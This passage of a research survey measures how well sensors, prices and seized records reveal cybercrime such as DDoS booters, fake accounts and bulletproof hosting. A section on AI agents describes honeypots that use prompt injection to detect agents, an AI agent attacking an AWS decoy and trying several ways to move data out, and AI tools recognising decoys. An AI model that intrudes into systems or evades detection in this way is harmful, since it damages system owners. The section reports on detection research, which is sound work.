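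The overlap also allows a capture-recapture estimate of how many targets both honeypots missed. AmpPot detected 56% of Hopscotch's targets, and Hopscotch detected 57% of AmpPot's. If detections were independent, the two together would have missed 19% of reflection targets (0.44 × 0.43). The true share could be higher, because an attack that uses thousands of servers is likely to include both honeypots, while a small one may include neither. It could also be lower, because the honeypots imitated partly different services, which reduces their overlap.

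The telescopes show how a small sensor can make a larger one's coverage look better than it is. The larger telescope, at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), monitors about 12 million addresses, and the smaller one, ORION, monitors about 500,000. UCSD missed 13% of the targets that ORION detected, but adding ORION to UCSD increases the number of targets by only about 2%, because ORION detected so few. ORION mostly detects large attacks, which a bigger telescope should also detect, so UCSD probably missed more than 13% of the smaller ones.

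### Ten data sets compared

Hiesgen and colleagues also compared these four academic sensors with data from the security companies Netscout and Akamai and from a European internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other. Each of these three industry sources supplied separate counts for direct and reflection attacks, so the comparison covered ten data sets.

The sources showed some of the same broad trends. Four of the five data sets on direct attacks showed a rise over the whole period, while Akamai's showed a slight fall. All five on reflection attacks showed a rise in 2020 and a fall in 2021. After that they diverged. In 2023 reflection attacks rose again in every data set except Hopscotch's, so an analyst who had only Hopscotch's data would have missed the recovery.

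The agreement was weaker when the counts were compared week by week. The researchers used a correlation score that is 1 when two counts always rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. For reflection attacks, the pairs with a statistically significant correlation scored between 0.17 and 0.59. Hopscotch had no significant correlation with either Netscout or Akamai.

Only 0.55% of the targets appeared at all four academic sensors. This figure is a poor measure of coverage because honeypots and telescopes detect different kinds of attack, so a target could appear at all four only if attackers used both kinds against it. ORION's small size limited the overlap further.

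The security company Netscout checked the academic list of targets against a data set covering about 28% of its own alerts. The four academic sensors together had recorded 23% of the targets in that data set, and no single sensor had recorded more than 15.2%. Together, they had recorded 33% of the targets in Akamai's data. Part of the gap exists because the academic sensors cannot detect some attacks and because Netscout had anonymised some addresses.

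The companies' own data are also incomplete. Akamai's data cover only customers who own a block of addresses that Akamai can reroute through its network, and Netscout left out alerts below medium severity. Any one of these sources can establish a minimum number of attacks but not the total, and even the direction of its trend may be specific to its customers or sensors.

### The takedown of December 2022

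Researchers can learn more by combining data from several sensors. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies an international police operation against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains (web addresses) belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 the police seized 13 more.

The researchers used 4.6 million attack records from Hopscotch, 9.8 million from AmpPot and 32.9 million from Netscout. They also visited 207 booters every Monday to record the attack totals that many of them advertised. Seized domains redirected visitors to a page the researchers hosted, which let the researchers count people still trying to reach a booter.

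Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave. They used a regression model to separate the takedown's effect from the existing trend and seasonal changes. The table converts the model's coefficients into percentages.

| Data set | Weekly attacks, before and after | Modelled fall (95% interval) | Modelled fall at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% (3% to 62%) | 37% |
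| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% (13% to 63%) | Not significant |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% (4% to 26%) | 18% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | Not significant | 20% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% (5% to 20%) | Not significant |

UDP and TCP are two standard ways of sending data over the internet. Booters commonly use UDP for reflection attacks because its return addresses are easy to forge.

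All four sources recorded a significant fall, though Netscout did so only for UDP attacks. Their estimates of its size differ, but the intervals are wide enough to overlap. The booters' totals are more than 100 times Netscout's, so the sources are much better for comparing changes than for counting attacks.

Christmas makes the cause of the 2022 drop harder to establish, because Hopscotch recorded almost as large a fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. AmpPot and the booters' totals showed no significant fall that year, which is some evidence that the police caused part of the 2022 drop. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound on the combined effect of the takedown and everything else that happened around that time.

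The effect lasted at most about six weeks. None of the sources showed a significant fall after the second wave. AmpPot's data are too noisy to rule one out, since the interval runs from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. But the booters' totals make a fall of more than 9% unlikely. Hiesgen and colleagues, using some of the same data, found no significant effect of either wave on long-term trends.

### How quickly booters replaced what they lost

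Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours, and 23 never did. That median covers only the booters that returned. Across all 48, it would be close to the time taken by the slowest to return. All 11 booters seized in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours, but nine of them had already survived the first wave, so they were probably better prepared or more committed than most.

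These nine returned a median of 27 hours after their second seizure. An operator who lost a domain every 142 days, the gap between the two waves, and took 27 hours to replace it would be offline less than 1% of the time. Some operators had bought spare domains in advance, so refusing a new application would not have stopped them.

This is good evidence that booters could replace domains quickly, but weaker evidence that they could replace servers, because seizing a domain cuts off a website's address without necessarily removing the machines behind it. The operators may also have moved to more tolerant suppliers. US companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first wave and 69% of those seized in the second, but the second wave included only 13 domains, so the difference could be due to chance.

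Customers were harder to replace. The domains that returned after the first wave drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the seized ones had. Attacks across the whole market still recovered in six weeks, partly because new booters opened and the two largest, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Many individual operators did much worse. Losing customers matters less to someone who needs a server only for their own use.

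### Decoys that look for AI agents

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) were the first to try to count AI agents among the attackers that reach a honeypot. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses in several countries, gave some of them sensitive-looking names, and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

The servers' responses contained hidden instructions aimed at language models, a technique called prompt injection. One instruction was to enter a particular command before continuing with the task. An ordinary attack script would ignore this, but an AI agent or a person might obey. To tell those two apart, the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need several seconds to read and type.

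By January 2025, after about three months, the servers had recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents, meaning attackers that followed the hidden instructions. One of the two cases described in detail had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests. The other often took more than ten seconds, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. The eight may therefore include people, and the count would miss any agent that ignored the instructions.

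Agents now ignore injected instructions more often because developers train models to resist them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that work without prompt injection. One offers login credentials but first requires the visitor to write a short explanation of the change they want to make. Models differ in how they phrase such text. In tests with 15 models, the researchers used these differences, along with any model name the agent gave, to identify the right model about 90% of the time on average. The writing still helped to identify the model when they told agents to give a false name. The researchers ran these agents themselves, so the results show how well the method can identify agents, but not how many are attacking real systems.

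Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided a case from the open internet in December 2026. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that an AI agent attacked one of the company's decoys for 12.7 minutes with almost no human help. A Taiwanese news report, *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026), adds that the agent took 94 actions and tried five ways of moving data out, switching whenever one failed. This switching is a better sign of an AI agent than speed, because a script can be just as fast.

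AWS also recorded a rise in hits on decoys that imitate AI software, from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. These are attacks *on* AI systems, and people or ordinary scripts may have carried out most of them. The total would also rise if AWS added more decoys or made them more convincing. The number of hits is not the number of attackers. In an earlier experiment described in *OllamaDrama* (2026), decoys imitating AI services received 16,682 attack requests in 20 days from only 1,229 internet addresses.

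A low count of agents is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them would touch a decoy. The later section on AI agents discusses that question.

### Attackers who avoid decoys

Honeypots mostly attract attackers who try every address they can find. Someone who wants to break into a particular bank has no reason to visit a decoy elsewhere. Reworr and Volkov list this as a limitation of their study, along with the small part of the internet their servers covered.

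Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI hacking tool identified publicly available honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when they did not. If capable attackers leave as soon as they recognise a decoy, the longer and more detailed recordings will mostly come from less careful attackers.

Even a honeypot that nobody could recognise would record attackers only after they had obtained a machine to attack from. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who took 53 sets of fake AWS credentials from decoys over six days and tried to use each set on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. All the traffic came from six machines in Google's cloud.

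The logs show that the operator had access to Google's servers, but not whether the operator had rented them under a false name, rented them openly or broken into someone else's account. The logs also don't show how many others Google had turned away. One machine can scan the internet all day, so a rise in honeypot traffic may mean that more criminals are getting servers, or that the same number are using them more heavily.

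## Prices in illicit markets

Providers rarely publish how many people they turn away, but the price of a fake account gives some information about failed attempts. To stay in business, sellers must charge enough to cover the attempts that fail as well as those that succeed.

### From price to success rate

Suppose each attempt to open an account costs a seller c and succeeds with probability q. The seller needs 1/q attempts on average to get one account, so each account costs c/q to produce. To break even, the seller has to charge a price p of at least that much:

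p ≥ c / q

Rearranging gives a minimum for the success rate:

q ≥ c / p

If each attempt to create a verified account uses up a 5-cent phone number, and the seller charges 10 cents per account, at least half of the attempts must succeed for the seller to break even. At a success rate of 25%, each account would cost 20 cents to produce, and the seller would lose 10 cents on every sale.

The true success rate may be well above the minimum. If 5 of the 10 cents go to profit and other expenses, only 5 cents are left for phone numbers, so every attempt must succeed. Outsiders rarely know a seller's profit, though seized or leaked records sometimes show it, as with the bulletproof host in the next section.

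Here q is the porosity that sellers face, and it includes accounts that nobody detects. But sellers who fail too often go out of business, so the price reflects how well the surviving specialists do, and a beginner would probably do worse.

The bound is also weak when attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent and an account sells for 10 cents, the price shows only that at least 1% of attempts succeed. Accounts can therefore be very cheap even when a check stops nearly every attempt.

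### When the bound is wrong

In each row of this invented example, an analyst believes that an attempt costs 5 cents, sees a price of 10 cents, and concludes that at least 50% of attempts succeed.

| Problem | What is really happening | Correct minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen inputs | The seller steals phone numbers, at a cost of 1 cent each | 10% |
| Reused inputs | The seller uses each 5-cent number for five attempts | 10% |
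| Subsidised sales | The seller loses 10 cents on each account to attract customers for other products | 25% |
| Fraud by the seller | The seller delivers only half of the accounts that customers pay for | 25% |
| Goods that soon fail | The provider closes 80% of the accounts within a day of sale | 50% for opening an account, 10% for opening one that lasts a day |

All five problems make the control look easier to evade than it may be. Overlooking some of the seller's costs is less serious, because the minimum is still valid, though lower than it could have been.

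### Twitter accounts in 2012 and 2013

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents. Each merchant's prices were fairly stable, with no increase larger than 3 cents.

Prices were this low even though one of Twitter's checks, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from software), defeated 92% of the merchants' attempts that encountered it. The merchants kept trying. Thomas and colleagues describe the CAPTCHA in their recommendations as preventing 92% of fraudulent *accounts*, but the figure is a share of attempts.

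The merchants' overall success rate was higher than 8%, because Twitter showed a CAPTCHA only when it saw several sign-ups from one internet address. Merchants had solved a CAPTCHA for 35% of the accounts the researchers bought. If every attempt without a CAPTCHA succeeded, 100 accounts would have taken about 500 attempts, 65 without a CAPTCHA and about 440 with one, for a success rate of about 20%. If each attempt cost a tenth of a cent, the price bound would give a minimum success rate of 2.5%, which is correct but too low to be very informative.

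Comparing prices within the same market can show how much a check costs sellers. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without. Email confirmation therefore added about 1.7 cents to the price of an account, although merchants could easily pass the check.

At the end of the study, Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts these merchants had created. The researchers immediately bought another 14,067 accounts from ten merchants. Listed prices had not risen noticeably, but 90% of the accounts were already suspended when they arrived. At 4 cents each, a working account would have cost 40 cents. Two weeks later, 54% of new purchases arrived suspended, so the cost of a working account fell to about 9 cents. Listed prices alone would not have shown the tenfold rise or the later fall.

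One shop also stopped selling Twitter accounts for a while. This would appear as a gap in a price series, even though the halt in sales was stronger evidence of disruption than a price rise would have been.

Prices can also lag behind changes in sign-up checks. Merchants had held the Twitter accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one merchant's accounts were nearly a year old. If Twitter had tightened its sign-up process, merchants could have kept selling old stock at the old price for weeks.

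### Phone-verified Google accounts

Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues took a similar approach to Google accounts in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014). They tracked 14 merchants' prices and bought 4,695 accounts that had passed Google's phone check. In the first batch of 2,217, every account worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. Prices ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand accounts.

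During the study, the price of the cheaper accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Merchants had begun getting free internet phone numbers in bulk, and for several months 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled for abuse had been verified with these numbers. In January Google blocked some of the numbers and restricted others, and the price returned to its earlier level. Most of the free numbers came from one carrier, whose numbers had verified 80% of the accounts in the researchers' earlier purchases but only 12% of those they bought in April.

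A fall in price alone could have had many causes. The recovery after Google acted makes it much more likely that the free numbers were responsible. Thomas and colleagues recommend using prices as an early warning that a defence is failing.

But the warning does not show how porosity changed. In the formula, a lower price can come from a lower c or a higher q. Free phone numbers mainly reduced c, so q, the chance that an attempt succeeded, could have stayed the same.

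The study also gives a real example of reused inputs. SIM cards cost 14 to 42 cents each, but the cheapest accounts cost 8.5 cents. If each attempt used a new 14-cent SIM, the minimum success rate would be 165%, which is impossible. Merchants got some phone numbers free and reused others, and fewer than 30% of the numbers in the data were unique. If a 14-cent SIM were used for five attempts, the minimum would be 33%.

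Both studies are more than a decade old, so they are better evidence of how prices respond to controls than of what an account costs today.

### Sellers who cheat

These researchers bought the accounts and could check them, but a listed price may come from someone with nothing to sell. Herley and Florêncio (2009) made this objection in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, which examined earlier research on open chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers and bank logins. One report found sellers asking between 50 cents and $12 for a card number, although the median victim of card fraud lost $350.

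Herley and Florêncio explain the low prices by the number of "rippers", who take the money and deliver nothing. Buyers cannot tell rippers from honest sellers, which creates what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. Suppose the values of the goods to their owners are spread evenly between nothing and $1, and every item is worth 50% more to a buyer. Everything would sell if buyers could judge quality, but when they cannot, a price of 60 cents attracts only owners who value their goods at 60 cents or less. Those goods are worth 30 cents on average to their owners and 45 cents to buyers, so nobody will pay 60. The same happens at any other price, and trade collapses.

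They also show how many rippers, or sellers who cheat their buyers, a low price might imply. Suppose banks stop 90% of card fraud, so a working card number brings in $35, and buyers want to double their money. A price of $3.50 makes sense if 80% of the numbers for sale are worthless, because ten numbers cost $35 and the two that work bring in $70. The 80% depends entirely on these assumptions. Nobody could measure the real share, because none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale.

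Rippers are a serious problem for the price bound because they have no production costs to cover. They can advertise at any price, so dividing c by that price cannot be used to estimate how often anyone gets past a control.

Allodi, Corradin and Massacci, in *Then and Now*, reply that criminals later learned to run better markets. They compared two forums:

- **Carders.de**, a German-language market whose database leaked in 2010, had a reputation system that failed. Banned users had *higher* scores on average than other users, and known rippers received as many offers to trade as everyone else.
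- **A Russian-language market for hacking tools**, which the researchers joined under cover in 2011, checked new members' backgrounds and limited how many reputation points they could award. Higher-ranking members generally had better scores. Moderators also held trials when a customer complained of fraud.

Allodi and colleagues describe three of these trials, over sums from $390 to $2,800. The forum found two sellers guilty and banned them, and cleared the third. The trials are good evidence that the forum enforced its rules, but they do not show how often sellers cheated. The researchers could not read members' private messages. They also chose a market that was still running, so survivorship bias may make such markets look more reliable than they usually are.

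Even on Carders.de, not all sellers were cheats with nothing to offer. In a sample of 50 private conversations, 43 began a trade and 27 ended in an agreement, but the messages do not show whether the goods arrived.

Test purchases provide more direct evidence against the objection. The Twitter merchants fulfilled 140 of the researchers' 144 orders. However, eight merchants tried to pass off a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. The merchants also resold 6% of the accounts to other people after the researchers had paid for them. This is far less fraud than Herley and Florêncio's example implies, but the researchers tested merchants before placing repeat orders, so a less careful buyer might have fared worse.

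### The Cambridge index

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) is a much larger and more recent source of prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, December 2025) introduced it as a daily record of SMS verification prices in 197 countries for more than 500 online platforms. The vendor of an SMS verification receives the code that a platform texts to a new user and passes it to the customer, who can then open an account without using their own phone number.

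The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. For the index, they chose vendors that made their price and stock data freely available and sold verifications of comparable quality. COTSI's *Methodology* gives the number as five. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the index uses four at a time and keeps others in reserve.

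The choice of vendors could affect the average price. One large vendor was left out partly because it was more expensive and required a login to see its prices. Vendors that sell only to trusted customers would be missing too.

The table shows average prices from July 2024 to July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
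| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

A Japanese phone number costs about 49 times as much as a British one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules for buying them. Both factors raise c, the cost of an attempt, so the price difference does not show that platforms reject Japanese numbers more often. A high price in one country also does not protect a platform that accepts numbers from anywhere, because a customer can buy a British number instead.

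The index price also covers only the code, which may not work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If both charged 10 cents and gave no refunds, a successful verification would cost an average of 48 cents from the first and 11 cents from the second. COTSI weights its average by the number of verifications each vendor has available, so a vendor with a large stock of phone numbers that often fail could make evasion look cheaper than it is.

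The University of Cambridge attributes much of the difference between the two vendors to the type of number. Platforms can often recognise virtual numbers, which companies buy in bulk, but find it harder to distinguish a fraudster's physical SIM from an ordinary customer's. One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, told The Jerusalem Post that with at least one service "we succeeded every time we tried". These tests are more useful than a bound inferred from the price because they measure q directly for one step of the sign-up process, but they do not show how long the accounts lasted.

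The bound is hard to apply to the index because vendors can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the research, says vendors recover the cost of the card by selling verifications for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from selling them for the rest. A vendor can therefore sell a verification for a little-used platform at almost any price, however strict that platform's checks are.

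The platforms on COTSI's list include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. A phone code may be only one of several checks these platforms require. A bank that also asks for a passport could be very hard to deceive even if the code costs 10 cents.

Prices for complete accounts are more relevant to payment controls, but they often come only from advertisements. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a website offering "verified" accounts on 11 platforms, including PayPal, for $2.10 to $40 each. Without test purchases, nobody can tell whether those accounts exist.

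### Price rises before elections

The Cambridge team also examined prices for eight major platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

They think the likely cause is higher demand from influence campaigns. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign needs local numbers to look convincing. A Facebook account registered in one country can post about an election in another without most users noticing.

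If so, prices rose without any change in the controls, and vendors could have been succeeding as often as before while making more profit. An analyst who assumed constant costs and profit margins would misread the 15% price rise for WhatsApp as a 13% fall in the success rate (1 / 1.15 = 0.87), for example from 50% to about 43%.

The demand explanation is plausible, particularly because the rise appeared on the two platforms where local numbers matter most. But prices would also rise if WhatsApp and Telegram tightened their checks before elections. Sales figures would help separate the two explanations, because higher demand should increase sales and tighter controls should reduce them, but COTSI records prices and available stock, not sales. Stock could fall in either case, because customers buy more or because vendors struggle to replace what they sell.

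The same problem can hide an improvement in controls. If a platform makes its checks twice as hard to pass just as demand collapses, vendors may accept lower profits and leave the price unchanged. Google's restrictions on free phone numbers are easier to interpret because the researchers knew when Google made the change and could see which carriers disappeared from later purchases.

### When a vendor or a country disappears

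SMS-Activate, one of the four vendors that The Jerusalem Post named as sources of the index's data, shut down within three weeks of the study's publication. Doğan's *I Tested 8 SMS Verification Services After SMS-Activate Shut Down* dates the closure to 22 December 2025, and Davis's *SMS Activate Alternatives* dates it to 29 December. Both are promotional posts about competing services, so neither is a strong source.

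It is unclear why SMS-Activate closed. News Anarchist's *SMS activate is gone anyone moved to HeroSMS* (2026) reports that a successor claims to use the same infrastructure. If that is true, the closure may have removed a brand without removing many phone numbers from the market. There seems to be no published analysis of prices after the closure.

Any such analysis would have to allow for the change in which vendors the index covers. Suppose four vendors with equal stock charge 10, 10, 10 and 30 cents, for an average of 15 cents. If the most expensive one closes, the average falls by a third to 10 cents, even though no vendor has cut its price and customers have fewer places to buy. Replacing it with a reserve vendor could move the average in either direction. Comparing only vendors that were open throughout would avoid this problem but leave out the ones that had to close.

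Russian prices are similarly hard to interpret. Vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers from September 2025, after a new law banned people from registering accounts for others. The $0.08 average is therefore for a product that these vendors stopped selling, although vendors based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries. An average of the remaining prices could rise just because the cheapest numbers were gone. The lack of a Russian price would be better evidence than such a rise that the law had disrupted the trade, at least among vendors who sell openly.

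## Seized and leaked records of criminal services

Police who seize a criminal seller's database can look up its costs and profits, which outsiders have to guess from its prices. Like other businesses, criminal firms need to keep track of who has paid, which server each customer rents and when the lease ends. Their records list customers and servers whether or not anyone outside noticed them, so they are the nearest thing to a full count of C + U, the actors who got through.

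The number of registered users in a service's records can overstate its number of customers. MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018, had 308,396 registered users. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) found that only 6,782 of them had ever bought a server. Most of the others appear to have been created artificially, in three bursts. The 6,782 are also accounts, so the number of people behind them may differ.

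### How researchers checked MaxiDed's records

MaxiDed's seized database runs from January 2011 to May 2018. MaxiDed ran an online marketplace where it and 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies (upstream providers), and it had no network of its own. Each offer stated which kinds of abuse, if any, the customer could commit. After a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from the upstream provider, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price.

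A criminal firm might falsify its records, so Noroozian and colleagues compared them with outside evidence. Police had tapped MaxiDed's server for more than two years before the seizure, and the intercepted data agreed with the database. Every offer in archived copies of the firm's website also appeared in the database. The wholesale prices recorded for a sample of more than 50 offers matched those of the upstream providers.

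The check on payments was less reassuring. Police had obtained ten days of records for one account at WebMoney, an online payment service, and only 17 of the 31 transactions in MaxiDed's database matched them. The paper counts this as support for the data and does not explain the other 14. The database also shows no orders for 76 days and no payments for 135 days, both in 2011. It therefore seems more reliable on servers than on payments.

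### Servers from 394 legitimate providers

The merchants obtained servers from 394 upstream providers. Fifteen of these hosted half of the abuse-tolerant servers that customers bought, and 57 hosted 80%. The other 337 averaged about five each over the whole period.

Some of the 394 providers may have had strong checks. A provider joined the list if it accepted even one order from a merchant, and the study has no figures for refused orders. A provider that turned away 99 orders in 100 would count the same as one that accepted them all.

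The providers also dealt with the merchant who placed the order, not the customer who would use the server. About 15 merchants therefore passed the providers' checks on behalf of thousands of customers. Two of them made 70% of the sales of abuse-tolerant servers. (The paper's conclusion gives 94%, but that is the share of the top five.) Counting every customer as someone who had beaten an identity check would greatly overstate how many people can do so.

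Outsiders would have struggled to detect this arrangement. One way to find bulletproof hosts is to look for blocks of internet addresses that a provider has publicly registered to a reseller. The researchers sampled servers at 22 reputable providers and found such a registration for only 24% of the servers. None of the registrations named MaxiDed.

Another method is to look for hosts that keep changing the networks that connect them to the internet, as complaints force them off one after another. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) tested this on a host that German police had seized in a former NATO bunker in 2019, and found no such changes in six years of routing data.

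### How long the servers lasted

Upstream providers cut off 1,898 of the 9,425 abuse-tolerant servers (20%) before the initial lease ended. The table groups servers by the riskiest use the seller allowed.

| Riskiest use allowed | Servers | Median lease | Cut off early | Approximate risk per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 4,831 | 91 days | 16% | 0.19% |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | 1,437 | 92 days | 18% | 0.22% |
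| VPNs and download servers | 2,834 | 90 days | 23% | 0.29% |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit medicines | 3,792 | 61 days | 20% | 0.36% |
| Scanning the internet for targets | 558 | 46 days | 15% | 0.36% |
| Forging return addresses | 804 | 31 days | 19% | 0.69% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes every server in a group had the median lease and faced the same risk each day.

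The similar shares of servers cut off early do not show that providers tolerated all kinds of abuse about equally, because customers chose shorter leases for riskier work. On any given day, servers that allowed forged return addresses, which reflection attacks require, were about three times as likely to be cut off as those for file sharing. At that higher daily risk, a 92-day lease would have ended early about 47% of the time, not 19%.

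Short leases also hide how long a server could have lasted. If a customer gives up a server after 31 days, the record shows only that it could last at least 31 days. The average recorded lifetime would therefore understate how long servers could last.

The first row also includes abuse, since some customers bought ordinary servers and misused them. This annoyed MaxiDed's staff because those customers should have paid for a more expensive package.

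### How much the blocklists missed

Blocklists are lists of internet addresses and websites that security organisations have linked to abuse. Noroozian and colleagues counted how many of MaxiDed's addresses appeared on each of several lists, but not how many appeared on at least one.

The lists' counts set an upper limit on the share of MaxiDed's addresses that were flagged. In 2016 four lists flagged 2, 12, 29 and 85 of its 985 addresses. Even if no address was on two lists, only 128 (13%) were flagged. The same calculation gives a maximum of 8% for 2017. The lists did better with domains, and one flagged 19% of the domains registered to MaxiDed's customers that year.

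These percentages probably understate how often the lists detected the abuse they were meant to catch. The lists covered spam, phishing and malware, but 45% of the abuse-tolerant servers were in the two groups for file sharing, VPNs and similar uses. If only a third of the addresses in 2016 hosted spam, phishing or malware, the lists could have caught up to 39% of those, which would still leave most of them unlisted.

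### Payments, prices and profit

MaxiDed offered 23 payment methods at one time or another. PayPal became much harder to use during 2015, and MaxiDed abandoned it in early 2018. Customers had begun paying in Bitcoin in large numbers at the end of 2013, and the firm added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017.

Noroozian and colleagues infer that payment companies were putting pressure on MaxiDed. This is plausible, but the payment records do not show why each method disappeared. Cryptocurrency replaced only some of the conventional methods. WebMoney worked throughout and brought in the most money, about $1.49 million. Bitcoin brought in $1.32 million and was about to overtake WebMoney when police closed the firm.

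At MaxiDed, a physical server that allowed abuse cost a median of $146 a month, 54% more than the $95 for one that did not. For virtual servers the prices were $35 and $25, a markup of 40%. Earlier anecdotes had suggested that bulletproof hosting was expensive. The paper compares broad types of server instead of identical machines, so better hardware may explain part of the difference. The markup was much larger for the riskiest uses. Packages that allowed forged return addresses cost a median of $174, about 3.5 times the price of a package that allowed no abuse.

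MaxiDed took in $3.4 million in total, including sales of ordinary servers, although the paper's introduction treats the whole amount as revenue from bulletproof hosting. Outside merchants supplied nearly all the abuse-tolerant servers and received $1.59 million, or 80% of their sales, so sales of abuse-tolerant servers probably came to no more than about $2 million.

MaxiDed had $280,618 left after paying merchants and upstream providers, and it still had to pay for staff, offices and equipment out of that. Margins were so thin that merchants cannot have spent much on failed attempts to get servers, although a refused order may have cost them nothing.

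MaxiDed paid out more than it took in during 2017 and 2018, yet it kept operating until the police intervened. This casts some doubt on Noroozian and colleagues' suggestion that even a small rise in costs could have made the business unsustainable. Its owners may have kept it running partly because their file-sharing service, DepFile, rented servers through it. DepFile left almost $400,000 in bills unpaid and made a profit of $4.4 million. Raising costs may do little to stop a host whose owners need its servers for another business.

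### Limited demand and limited supply

MaxiDed had only 1,620 active servers at its peak, including ordinary ones. A reader might conclude from that number alone that strict providers had kept criminal hosting small.

But low volume can result from either low demand or limited supply. Suppose researchers find 900 criminal servers. If there were 1,000 attempts to rent one, porosity was 90% and demand was the main limit. If there were 90,000 attempts, porosity was 1% and supply was the main limit. A newcomer making one attempt would very probably get a server in the first case and almost certainly fail in the second.

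Noroozian and colleagues conclude that demand limited sales on MaxiDed. Merchants advertised 14,931 abuse-tolerant packages over seven years, and customers bought only 3,066 of them, some many times over. When police closed the site, 2,921 packages were still on offer. If supply had limited sales, merchants should have sold out and prices should have risen far above the cost of the servers.

The unsold packages are weaker evidence of what merchants could supply than the servers customers received. Merchants copied many of the packages from upstream providers' websites and rented a server only after a customer had paid, so an unsold package cost them little. Nobody tested whether they could have delivered all 14,931. But the merchant who specialised in high-risk packages had servers running throughout the period the researchers charted, even for the riskiest uses.

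Demand for MaxiDed's servers is also only part of criminals' demand for servers. Someone who can open an account with an ordinary provider under a false name, or break into another company's machine, has no reason to pay a 40% markup. A small market for bulletproof hosting therefore does not prove that controls on compute are hard to evade. Demand could be low because ordinary providers are easy to deceive, or because few people want to commit crimes that require a server.

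### Customers who drew no complaints

Even a complete customer list may not reveal all the abuse of a service, as the records of another Dutch host show. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) studied a company, which they do not name, with a long reputation for tolerating abuse. FIOD, which also carried out the May 2026 seizure, raided the company in 2020 and copied its records.

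The company received 1.3 million abuse reports in nine years. Bijmans and colleagues could link only 2.6% of them to a message from the company telling a client about the complaint, or 9.7% when they excluded copyright complaints, which made up 77% of the total. A few very active organisations sent many of the copyright complaints, including one that sent 126,085, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of offenders.

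The researchers could link reports to 3,114 of the company's 16,030 registered clients, or 19%. Any study based on complaints would miss the other 81%, who appear in the database. Many of them may have been honest, while others may have committed abuse that nobody noticed or reported, so the lack of complaints does not show how they used their servers.

The raid did not close the company, which was still operating in 2025.

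### The Media Land leak

Leaks can expose similar records without a police operation, but it is harder to know whether leaked files are genuine and complete. Outpost24's *Threat Context monthly, April 2025* (2025) reports that internal data from Media Land, a Russian bulletproof host, appeared on Telegram on 28 March 2025.

*Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that the leaked files covered who had bought servers, how they had paid and what they had hosted, and that some files were as recent as February 2025. The leaker was unknown. The hosting provider's public face, who uses the name Yalishanda, acknowledged only a technical issue.

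Later official statements make it likely that Media Land served major criminals, but they do not confirm individual entries in the leaked files or the number of customers. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land in November 2025, and the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* names the ransomware groups LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta among its customers. The governments' announcements do not mention the leaked files, and Cimpanu does not describe any check as strong as the wiretap in the MaxiDed case.

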